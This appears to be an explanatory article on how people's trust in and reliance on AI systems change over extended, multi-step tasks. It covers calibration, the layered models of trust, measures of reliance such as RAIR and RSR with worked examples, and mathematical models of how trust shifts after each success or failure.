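# How human trust in AI develops and shifts over extended collaborative tasks

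## Trust, reliance and extended tasks

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's attitude that an AI system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers have studied trust in machines since the 1980s, at first mostly with automated controls in factories, aircraft and ships, and much of the vocabulary for trust in AI comes from that work. Most experiments on AI have tested only whether a person accepts a single piece of right or wrong advice. But people increasingly use AI for work that runs over hours or weeks, in which the system gathers evidence, drafts plans and sometimes works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions with software tools. During such work, both a person's trust and the share of the job they hand over can rise and fall.

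### Attitude and behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most widely used definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An "agent" here is any machine or person that acts on someone's behalf, not just an AI system with tools. By this definition, trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain and the person depends on the machine for something they want.

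Reliance is the behaviour of accepting what the AI produces, delegating to it, or acting on its output. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance, using a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this model, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See objected that such definitions confuse trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill. If an overworked clerk hands a task to a machine, the handover alone is weak evidence of the clerk's attitude to it.

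People can trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it, but has no time to switch it on. The effort of using a system can also prevent reliance. An accountant might trust an AI system to reconcile a short ledger, but do it by hand because uploading and explaining the files would take longer.

People also commonly rely on AI systems they trust little or not at all, and this can be sensible. For example, the coordinator of an emergency line might let an AI system take notes during a call, even though she expects them to be worse than her own, so that she can give the caller her full attention. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US committee report on research into teams of people and AI, accepts that relying on a machine that does a task worse than a person would can be appropriate if it frees the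 person for something more important.

Lee and See group the information people base their trust on into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). A person may trust a medical chatbot because its past answers were good, because it draws on sources they respect, or because a hospital commissioned it. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. If someone trusts the chatbot only because its past answers were good, a bad answer removes a large part of their reason for trusting it.

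### Calibration, overreliance and underreliance

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the AI and how reliable it is on the task at hand. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust lies below it, where trust falls short.

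They add two properties that are important for long tasks. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's performance changes trust only slightly. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular parts of the machine (functional specificity) or particular moments (temporal specificity). For example, if an AI system summarises documents very well but adds up columns of figures badly, a user who trusts it moderately for everything may be right on average but wrong about both functions.

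Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Older work uses "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same failures. Lee and See give real cases of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. The ship case is more relevant to extended tasks because the crew had a whole day to notice the problem.

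Overtrust is an attitude and overreliance is an act, and a user whose trust is well calibrated can still overrely. Suppose a system gives the right answer 90 times in 100, and its user knows the exact rate. If she accepts all 100 answers, she overrelies ten times. If she rejects ten at random to match the error rate, she can expect to accept nine wrong answers and discard nine right ones, which is no improvement. To do better, she has to find out which answers are wrong by checking, which means any effort to establish whether output is right before using it. The National Academies committee notes conflicting results on whether calibration improves joint performance. It quotes an explanation for some of them, which is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. Someone who correctly doubts the machine in such a case has no better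 answer to use instead.

### Three layers of trust

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir extended Lee and See's account with a model that separates trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) describe the factors that influence each layer.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Age, gender, culture and personality shape it. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as task difficulty, workload and risk, and on internal ones, such as mood, self-confidence, attention and knowledge of the subject. Learned trust comes from experience of how the technology performs. In this model, a system's appearance or way of speaking matters only to the extent that people think it affects performance.

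*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides learned trust into initial learned trust, which a person has before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

| Layer | Example | Can it change during a task? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A general wariness of automated systems | Hardly; it shifts over long experience, if at all |
| Situational | Less willingness to accept a draft when the stakes go up | Yes, from one step to the next |
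| Initial learned | Expectations from reviews or colleagues | No; it is the starting point |
| Dynamic learned | Growing confidence after several good summaries | Yes, as experience builds up |

Changes in trust within a task therefore come from situational trust and dynamic learned trust. The two are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. If a user stops accepting the AI's suggestions partway through a task, she may have learned that the suggestions are poor, or the work may have become riskier. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, criticise Hoff and Bashir's model because researchers interpret the two terms differently or use them interchangeably. They prefer to separate what people expect before use from what they adjust through use. In their account, a driver's trust affects whether she relies on the car in a given situation. She then watches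 what the car does and corrects her mental model of it, which informs her next decision.

That loop has two consequences for AI at work. First, people learn from watching the system perform, so someone who never delegates a certain kind of task gets little direct evidence of how the system handles it. Second, hours of use are a poor measure of experience. Walker and colleagues would count a driver who has used an automated system many times, but only on wide motorway curves, as still inexperienced. By the same reasoning, a user who has received fifty good summaries of news articles knows rather little about how the same system handles a contract.

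*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) instead divides trust into four stages: dispositional, initial, ongoing and post-task. The last is useful for studying work that resumes the next day, since people return with roughly the same trust they had when they stopped. None of these schemes deserves great confidence as a description of AI users in particular. *Trust in AI Revisited* describes the frameworks that the field has borrowed from automation as largely theoretical and insufficiently validated. They are useful here mainly for distinguishing kinds of change in trust.

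### What makes a task extended

An extended task consists of many steps, with earlier results shaping later ones. For example, an employee of a small charity might spend two weeks working with an AI system to find out why donations have fallen and what to do about it. On Monday the system sorts donors into groups. On Wednesday it charts giving by group, and on Friday it drafts a plan for winning back the group that seems to have stopped giving. If the sorting was wrong, the chart may be calculated correctly but use the wrong groups, and the plan may look reasonable to anyone who checks it only against the chart.

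Small error rates compound over a chain of steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Real work rarely meets these conditions, since a later step may expose an earlier mistake and one misunderstanding at the start can spoil several steps. But the calculation shows why trust that suits a single step may be too high for the whole chain.

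Goals also change along the way. The charity's board may decide in the second week that it cares more about keeping regular donors than about winning back lapsed ones. The psychologist Robert Hoffman writes in *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation* (2013) that people doing complex work normally clarify and adapt their goals while pursuing them. Reliability therefore depends on the current goal, since output that served last week's may not serve this week's. The National Academies committee points out that most writing on trust assumes that person and machine share a goal, and that this assumption deserves examination. It adds that people may distrust an AI system that performs well, because the system acts on a wider range of information than they can see and its choices seem to conflict with their own aims.

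*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that an AI system that carries memory forward changes its behaviour over time in response to its user. Someone who calibrated their trust in the first week may be working with a somewhat different system by the third.

Ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer after a decision, is often late or absent in extended work. The charity will not know for a year whether its plan worked, and even then a recession or a rival appeal might explain the result. Intelligence analysts have long faced the same difficulty. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reproduces a table from a US military intelligence course that grades problems from "simplistic" to "indeterminate". Simplistic problems involve looking up a fact, with little judgement and no follow-up needed. Indeterminate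 problems involve predicting future events, where facts play their smallest role and the chance of error is highest. Most of the AI advice that researchers can score against a known answer concerns problems near the simplistic end.

### Sensemaking, planning and situated cognition

Much extended work with AI involves sensemaking, or building an account of an unclear situation by gathering evidence and revising how it is framed. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) described it as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer questions specific to the task. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who also worked on that paper, later studied how intelligence analysts do this. Pirolli presents the result as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, a person searches for information, filters it, and reads and extracts what seems useful. In the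 sensemaking loop, the person develops a mental model over several rounds until it fits the evidence as well as possible. The person moves in both directions, using evidence to form a theory and using the theory to look for more evidence.

One of Pirolli's everyday examples is choosing a laptop. A buyer might begin by comparing processors and prices, notice that reviewers keep complaining about battery life, and realise that she needs a machine for long train journeys. Some of the reviews she discarded earlier now matter. An AI system that filtered them out based on her original question made no mistake at the time, which is partly why reliance in sensemaking is hard to score.

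Hoffman regards continual replanning as the usual case, and following a plan to the letter as the exception. A family moving house, for example, may have to rearrange half its plans when the sale slips by three days. He builds on the psychologist Gary Klein's idea of "flexecution" (flexible execution), in which people revise the plan, and sometimes the goal, as they act. Someone working with AI therefore has to decide whether to rely on it when they first accept a plan and again at each revision.

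Situated cognition is the view that thinking depends on the setting, tools and people with which it is done. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people draw on plans as they act, but that plans do not fully determine what they do. A canoeist can study the rapids from the bank and choose a route, but once afloat she steers by what the water does. Edwin Hutchins, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship and described how the work of fixing its position was spread across several people, their instruments and the chart. Similarly, a cook who lines up the spices and moves each jar aside after using it can see what has gone into the pot and does not have to remember it.

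An AI system can become part of such a setting. When a person thinks with its notes, summaries and half-finished drafts, there may be no clear moment at which the person receives advice and accepts or rejects it. In Hoffman's model, people who work through instruments have to make sense of the world and the instrument together, and trust arises in the interplay between the two. A forecaster who sees an odd patch on the weather radar has to ask whether it is a storm or a fault in the radar, and the answer affects both her forecast and how far she trusts the radar.

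### Trust as a process

Studies of trust had rarely followed people through work of this kind. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had asked the National Academies committee for research priorities, and in 2022 the committee complained that a strict definition of trust had confined the field to studying what makes people rely on or comply with a machine under risk. It wanted researchers to study trust as a process that develops over many interactions and decisions and affects outcomes such as cooperation. The committee called the existing work useful, but thought that cataloguing the factors that influence trust might do little to explain how trust evolves in real settings. It asked for models of how trust evolves, and for research on how organisations and changing goals affect that process.

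The idea of trust as a process was not new in 2022. Lee and See had already described trust and reliance as a loop, in which the results of relying on a machine feed back into trust. Measurement had lagged behind the theory. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most earlier studies measured trust once, typically with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, and in this way identified more than two dozen factors that influence it. A single final score cannot distinguish trust that climbed steadily from trust that collapsed halfway through and then recovered.

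## What single-answer tests measure and what they miss

Most experiments on reliance use a single-answer test. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again, and the researchers score the answers against a known correct answer. The design comes from psychological studies of advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor system because a judge makes the decision and an advisor only recommends. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how appropriately people relied on AI, and 20 of them used a version of this two-step design. The design works well for studying one decision, but extended tasks often break its assumptions.

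### The standard design

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. A participant reads a profile of someone, chooses between two possible predictions about that person, and rates their own confidence from 1 to 7. They then see an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and must select the features the AI highlighted to show they have read the explanation. Finally, they predict again and give a new confidence rating.

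Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice lets researchers tell whether someone followed the AI or already agreed with it, but it may also change how people behave. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered law school admission questions and estimated quantities on their own before they saw a language model's advice. The researchers chose this two-stage design because people who see the advice alongside the question have less reason to engage with it, which can make overreliance artificially high.

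### Measures of reliance

The simplest measures ignore whether anyone is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two of them:

- **Agreement fraction**: the number of final answers that match the AI's, divided by the number of all answers.
- **Switch fraction**: the number of answers that the person changed to match the AI's, divided by the number of questions on which the two first disagreed.

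Someone who accepts everything scores 1 on both, whether the AI is excellent or useless. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that take correctness into account:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)**: of the questions that the person first got wrong and the AI got right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)**: of the questions that the person first got right and the AI got wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

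A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Both ratios leave out questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because researchers can't tell whose judgement the person relied on in those cases. Researchers need both ratios because someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while someone who never switches scores the reverse.

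### A worked example

Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, first alone and then with advice.

| Before the advice | Questions | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the AI is right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| Only she is right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 75 |

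Her RAIR is 21/30, or 0.70, and her RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. Her final accuracy is 75%, compared with 60% for her alone and 80% for the AI alone. The advice helped her, but she would have scored higher if she had accepted all of it. Her agreement fraction is 87/100. She switched in 27 of the 40 disagreements (21 times rightly and 6 times wrongly), so her switch fraction is about 0.68.

The two ratios also show how well she told good advice from bad. When she and the AI disagreed, she switched to its answer 70% of the time if it was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong, only a small difference. If she had switched in 27 randomly chosen disagreements out of the 40, she could have expected 23.5 right answers, and she got 25. Almost all her improvement came from following a system that is usually right, rather than from judging when to follow it.

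The amount of overreliance in the example depends on the definition. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used an older approach, which counts any final answer that matches a wrong AI answer as overreliance. By that count, she overrelied 16 times. Schemmer and colleagues would count only six, because in the other ten cases the AI confirmed a mistake she had already made.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the older approach can lead to contradictions. In the example, her 16 cases of overreliance outnumber her nine cases of underreliance, so she seems to have followed the AI too much, yet following it every time would have raised her accuracy. To avoid this, they separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker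 who has the same information, and then with one who must also follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

If the questions contained enough information to show who was right each time, an ideal decision-maker would score 90%, or 87% if limited to 27 switches. Our participant therefore lost 3 points by following the AI slightly too rarely and 12 points by following it on the wrong questions. Telling her to change how much she trusts the AI would recover few of the 12 points unless it also helped her see which answers were wrong.

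In their own 2023 experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 199 participants sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, a statistically borderline result, while RSR hardly changed (72% and 69%). This suggested that explanations could reduce underreliance without increasing overreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but found no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. People followed the AI more, which improves overall appropriate reliance whenever the AI is right more often than not.

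The hotel experiment also shows that an AI's reliability in such tests can be artificial. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it would be right on exactly half of them, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. A participant who accepted nearly all of its answers would have scored badly, but would have done well on the model's usual mix of reviews.

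### Four assumptions

The design assumes that each question has a known correct answer, that the person forms their own answer before seeing the advice, that the questions are independent, and that the advice arrives all at once. The hotel reviews meet all four assumptions fairly well, but extended tasks often do not.

Some steps of an extended task have known answers. In the earlier example of a charity with falling donations, anyone can check whether the AI system added up last year's gifts correctly. Researchers cannot score the decision to concentrate on lapsed donors in the same way. When a choice has no single correct answer, they can record only whether the person deferred to the AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that a language model's output can be partly correct, which a right-or-wrong score does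 not record.

Researchers can get round this problem by planting errors. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip with the help of AI suggestions. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and the researchers counted how many of these each person submitted. This count measures overreliance in an open-ended task without requiring an initial answer from participants or a single correct answer. But it covers only the planted errors. Participants could also copy suggestions without penalty, so some may have submitted bad ideas without believing them, because they did not much care.

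Requiring a first answer is a bigger problem, since people often turn to AI because they don't have one yet. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT-4 during university quizzes in autumn 2023. They had no first answers, so they recorded whether ChatGPT's advice was correct and relevant, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. In 21% of conversations, the student followed correct and relevant advice and still got the answer wrong. One student got the right formula for entropy from ChatGPT but divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they used degrees Celsius instead of kelvins.

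That student took the good advice but misapplied it. RAIR would count this as underreliance, because it treats a wrong final answer as a failure to take the advice, but misapplying advice calls for a different remedy. The exact share of such cases may not carry over to today's systems. Zheng and colleagues also used an AI model to label most of the conversations, after it had matched human labels in over 85% of the cases they checked. But the same thing can happen whenever advice is only part of the answer.

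Asking people for a first answer may also affect how much they then rely on the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58). This was an exploratory analysis of 27 people, and it does not show that answering first makes anyone more resistant to the AI's answer. But if committing to an answer does make people more confident in it, single-answer tests will underestimate reliance in work where the AI writes the first draft.

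Researchers try to keep each answer independent of the others. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants no feedback during the 16 reviews, so one review taught them little about how far to rely on the AI in the next. People do learn during extended work, and a ratio that pools all the questions can hide this. In the worked example, the participant's RAIR would still be 0.70 if she had switched to the AI's answer on all of the first 15 occasions when only the AI was right, but on just six of the last 15. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, warns that the way people learn to rely on a dependable AI can become harmful when its quality drops.

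Linked steps also differ in importance, but RAIR and RSR give every question the same weight. Accepting a wrong grouping of the charity's donors on the first day would count the same as accepting a wrong figure in the last paragraph of the report.

The advice in a single-answer test is a complete recommendation, such as "fake" or "genuine". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliance in this sense as choosing between two separate predictions that do not interact. Writing with AI does not fit this description. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) notes that students who write with AI have no discrete recommendation to accept or reject, because they go back and forth with it and produce the text jointly.

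*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) measures this kind of work by the share of the final text that comes from the AI's suggestions. The researchers look for strings of, for example, ten consecutive words that first appeared in a suggestion, and exclude any the person had already typed into the prompt. A second version compares meanings to catch paraphrases. Neither shows whether the person checked the text or whether the text was good. Both may also miss broader influence, such as when someone takes the idea for a report from the AI and then writes all of it herself.

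### Delegating and adopting

People can rely on AI by adopting its output after seeing it, or by delegating a task before there is any output, as they do when they set an agent to work. Single-answer tests measure only the first kind of reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both in the same people. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 expert players, in nine teams, played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents.

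Each round began with a question that tested delegation. A moderator read out clues, from hard to easy, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and shut it out of the question. Teams could not inspect an agent's answer in advance, but between rounds they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. One team asked to do so after its agent heard a few words about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

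A team that answered correctly moved on to a three-part bonus question, which worked much like a single-answer test. The players agreed on a guess, saw their two agents' guesses with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Muted agents still made suggestions here, so a team could refuse to let an agent answer for it and still use the agent's knowledge. A single score for "reliance on the agent" would have combined these two decisions.

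The teams were very good at adopting correct answers. Their first guesses were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time, compared with 59% for an agent picked at random. In the published version of the study, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and that the AI misled them in 1.5% of cases.

Muting was harder to time. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents, but only 9% of their muting decisions came at the best moment and 73% came too late, when the agent might already have lost them points. The standard was severe, because Gor and colleagues compared the teams with an imaginary player who knew in advance how every agent would perform. The teams still made 79% of the gain possible for such a player. Someone deciding whether to delegate to an agent has no answer to check for faults, as they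 would when deciding whether to adopt one, so they have to go by the agent's record and the kind of task.

The bonus questions also cast doubt on the assumptions of single-answer tests. In about half of the cases, the players had no first guess or little confidence in it, and in those cases they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time. Agreement between person and AI, which RAIR and RSR leave out, had a large effect. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong guess, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 61% of the time. In 5.5% of the cases where players and agents were all wrong at first, the team still arrived at the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases from their measure because they reflect collaboration more than reliance, but a manager assessing whether the team worked well would surely want to include them.

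Over the rounds, the players also got better at picking the right agent when their two agents disagreed, from 27% of cases to 75%. Sessions lasted about two hours, so the tournaments cannot show whether this improvement continues over weeks. The exact error rates may not apply elsewhere, because the agents ran on models that newer ones have surpassed, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers targeted weaknesses of both people and AI.

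### The case against reliance as a measure

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measuring reliance gives a misleading picture of whether AI that supports doctors' decisions is useful. They criticize the field, including their own earlier studies, for focusing on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which they call a "trap" after the initials.

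Single-answer tests can miss how people rely on AI in practice, partly because reliance is often partial. A doctor may follow some parts of a treatment recommendation and not others, depending on how urgent the case is, or may take an idea from the recommendation without accepting it. The tests may also give the AI an unrealistic role. In an experiment, the doctor reviews a case and then consults the AI, but in a hospital the same prediction might appear only after the doctor has entered an order, when it is no longer useful.

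Third, the AI's task may be only part of what the doctor is trying to do. A wrong diagnosis from the AI could prompt her to run another test or arrange an early follow-up, which might help the patient. A single-answer test would record only that the AI had misled her. Fourth, AI can be valuable in ways that nobody planned. Doctors may use an AI system's explanation to talk to a patient or justify a decision to a colleague, even if it doesn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

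The third reason matters most for extended tasks because it implies that a score on one step can be misleading about the whole task. The effect can also go the other way, since a doctor who rightly accepts a correct diagnosis may still choose a poor treatment. It is unclear how often such reversals happen. Sivaraman and colleagues give examples in their position paper but do not estimate how often the usual scores mislead.

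They do not want researchers to abandon these measures entirely, but recommend deciding which behaviour to measure and then making the setting as realistic as possible. In a study of X-ray diagnosis, for instance, radiologists could write their findings in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a label. They also warn that results for AI in one role, such as an expert colleague, may not hold for another, such as an alert system.

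### The case for controlled tests

The main argument for controlled tests is that causes are hard to establish in realistic studies. Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they acknowledge that they could not rule out other causes, since a confident agent may also give better explanations or face easier questions. Researchers can rule these out by assigning explanations at random.

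When the correct answers are known, researchers can also separate effects that an average would hide. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw the AI's two leading candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it had got wrong. Most of the benefit came from cases where the AI was already right, so the overall improvement does not by itself show that the display helped people judge the AI's answers.

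Controlled tests can also measure change over time. Liu proposes a stress test in which researchers measure how well people perform, deliberately make the AI less reliable, and then track how far performance falls and whether it recovers. Liu tried this on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In chess, performance fell sharply when the AI's advice got worse and then partly recovered. In trip planning, people seemed to cope less well with bad advice on more complex trips, but much of this difference disappeared once Liu accounted for their initial performance. Without that baseline, researchers could have blamed the AI for difficulties that people had from the start.

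A standard design should also make studies easier to compare, but so far it has mostly not done so. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported accuracy, ten reported RAIR and eight reported the switch fraction. Two experiments may therefore follow the same three steps without sharing a reliance measure. Twenty of the 22 studies relied mainly on lay participants, often for tasks outside their expertise, and few studies in the field tracked how reliance changed.

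The argument about identifying causes is stronger, but it supports random assignment and known errors, which researchers can also use in tasks with many steps, as some have begun to do. The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) moves from loan decisions and logic puzzles to fact-checking in several stages and to agents that plan and then act. In these later tasks, researchers can examine reliance on individual steps as well as on the final result.

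## How trust changes after each success or failure

Each result people see from an AI during a long task can change how far they trust it with the next step. Researchers have modelled these changes mathematically since the early 1990s. Most of their models assume that people find out whether the machine was right, but people working with AI often don't.

### Trust and self-confidence

In 1992 Lee and Moray studied trust using a simulated pasteurisation plant, which people could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. In their model, trust at each moment depends on trust a moment earlier, how well the plant is running, and whether a fault has just occurred, so a single fault can lower trust for some time. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that faults affected operators' trust over several trials.

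To illustrate this carry-over, suppose an operator's trust always moves halfway from its old level to the level that the latest result deserves. Her trust is at 80 out of 100 when she sees a fault that deserves 40, so it drops to 60. The machine then works perfectly again, which deserves 80, but her trust climbs back in steps, to 70, 75 and 77.5.

Operators also compare the machine with themselves. Someone who rates an automatic pump at 60 and her own skill at 40 will tend to leave the pump on automatic, but if she rates her skill at 80, she will tend to take over. Reliance therefore tends to follow trust minus self-confidence, as Lee and Moray set out in a 1994 paper. In Lee's thesis, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Those percentages include the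 biases, which matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so trust and self-confidence may explain less on their own.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found a similar pattern with AI. They asked 240 US adults to spot grammatical errors, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, and then saw the correct answer. They also rated, out of 100, the AI's chance of being right and their own ability. A ten-point higher rating of the AI raised the odds that participants let it answer by about 21%, and a ten-point higher rating of their own ability lowered those odds by about 14%.

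Reliance can therefore rise during a task while trust stays the same. An employee who has drafted her own letters all week may give the statistics to the AI on Friday because she doubts her own ability with them, even if she trusts the AI no more than she did on Monday.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its level a moment earlier, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles as people gain experience. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) calls these properties continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Muir and Moray reported early evidence of negativity bias in 1996, when they found that any sign of incompetence in automation reduced operators' trust, even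 if it did not affect overall performance.

The model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones:

- Trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which always lies between 0 and 1.
- Each success adds a fixed amount, the success weight, to *a*.
- Each failure adds another fixed amount, the failure weight, to *b*.

Guo and Yang describe trust at each moment with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The model is named after this distribution. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent what the person expects before seeing any results.

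For example, suppose a user starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, and has a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3.

| What she has seen | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Five successes | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Five successes, then a failure | 11 | 7 | 0.61 |
| The same, then nine more successes | 20 | 7 | 0.74 |
| Twenty successes | 26 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Twenty successes, then a failure | 26 | 7 | 0.79 |

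One failure after five successes erases nearly all the trust she gained from them, and she needs nine more successes to return to her previous level. A failure after 20 successes lowers her trust by only 0.08, compared with 0.12 after five.

A failure after a longer run of successes lowers trust less, but it takes more successes to repair. When the success weight is 1, the number of successes needed to make up for a failure is the failure weight times *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the totals just before the failure. After five successes, this is 3 × 11/4, or 8.25, so repair takes nine successes. After 20, it is 3 × 26/4, or 19.5, so repair takes 20.

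In this model, a failure can change trust less than a success does, even with a higher weight, when trust is already low and has little room to fall. If the user starts out distrustful, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, a success raises her trust from 0.20 to 0.27, while a failure lowers it only to 0.15.

If the AI's reliability, *r*, stays constant, trust eventually settles at (*r* × success weight) / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight). With equal weights, trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.90. With a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3, it settles at 0.75. If we read trust as the share of right answers a person expects, negativity bias makes them underestimate the AI however much experience they have.

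Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials in about an hour. Participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats with the help of an imperfect automatic detector. They rated their trust after every trial. For most participants, the failure weight was higher than the success weight.

The Beta model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.14 for another rival. The comparison somewhat favoured the Beta model, because Guo and Yang removed the rival models' inputs about people's behaviour, such as taking over from the machine. The predictions also relied on each person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error grew to 0.085.

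Some participants did not fit the model. Guo and Yang sorted people into three groups, and an average over all three would describe each of them poorly. Trust among the "Bayesian decision makers" followed the drones' record and settled down. Trust among the "oscillators" kept swinging, and trust among the "disbelievers" stayed close to zero whatever the drones did.

### Right advice protects trust more than it builds it

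*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) uses a different kind of model, called a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few states of trust. The researchers cannot observe the state directly, so they infer it from whether the person accepts the AI's advice. After each decision, the person may stay in the same state or move to another, with probabilities that depend on the latest outcome and on how much is at stake.

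Researchers fitted a model of trust to the decisions of 245 people, who each judged, with advice from an AI, whether 20 strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 15 times out of 20, and participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. A version of the model with three states, which the researchers labelled low, medium and high trust, fitted the data best. It predicted individual decisions better than a model in which people simply weigh the likely gains and losses of accepting the advice.

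People were less likely to drop to a lower state of trust when the AI had just been right than when it had just been wrong, whether or not they had taken its advice. For example, people with high trust who had accepted the advice were about 15 percentage points more likely to keep that level of trust if the advice proved right. But right advice made people only slightly more likely to move to a higher state if they had rejected it, and no more likely if they had accepted it. One possible reason is that people who accept advice already expect it to be right, so they learn little when it is.

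Higher stakes made trust slightly more stable. When a wrong answer lost people 20 points instead of 5, they were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to stay in the same trust state. The stakes were only small bonus payments.

### Early errors, late errors and recovery

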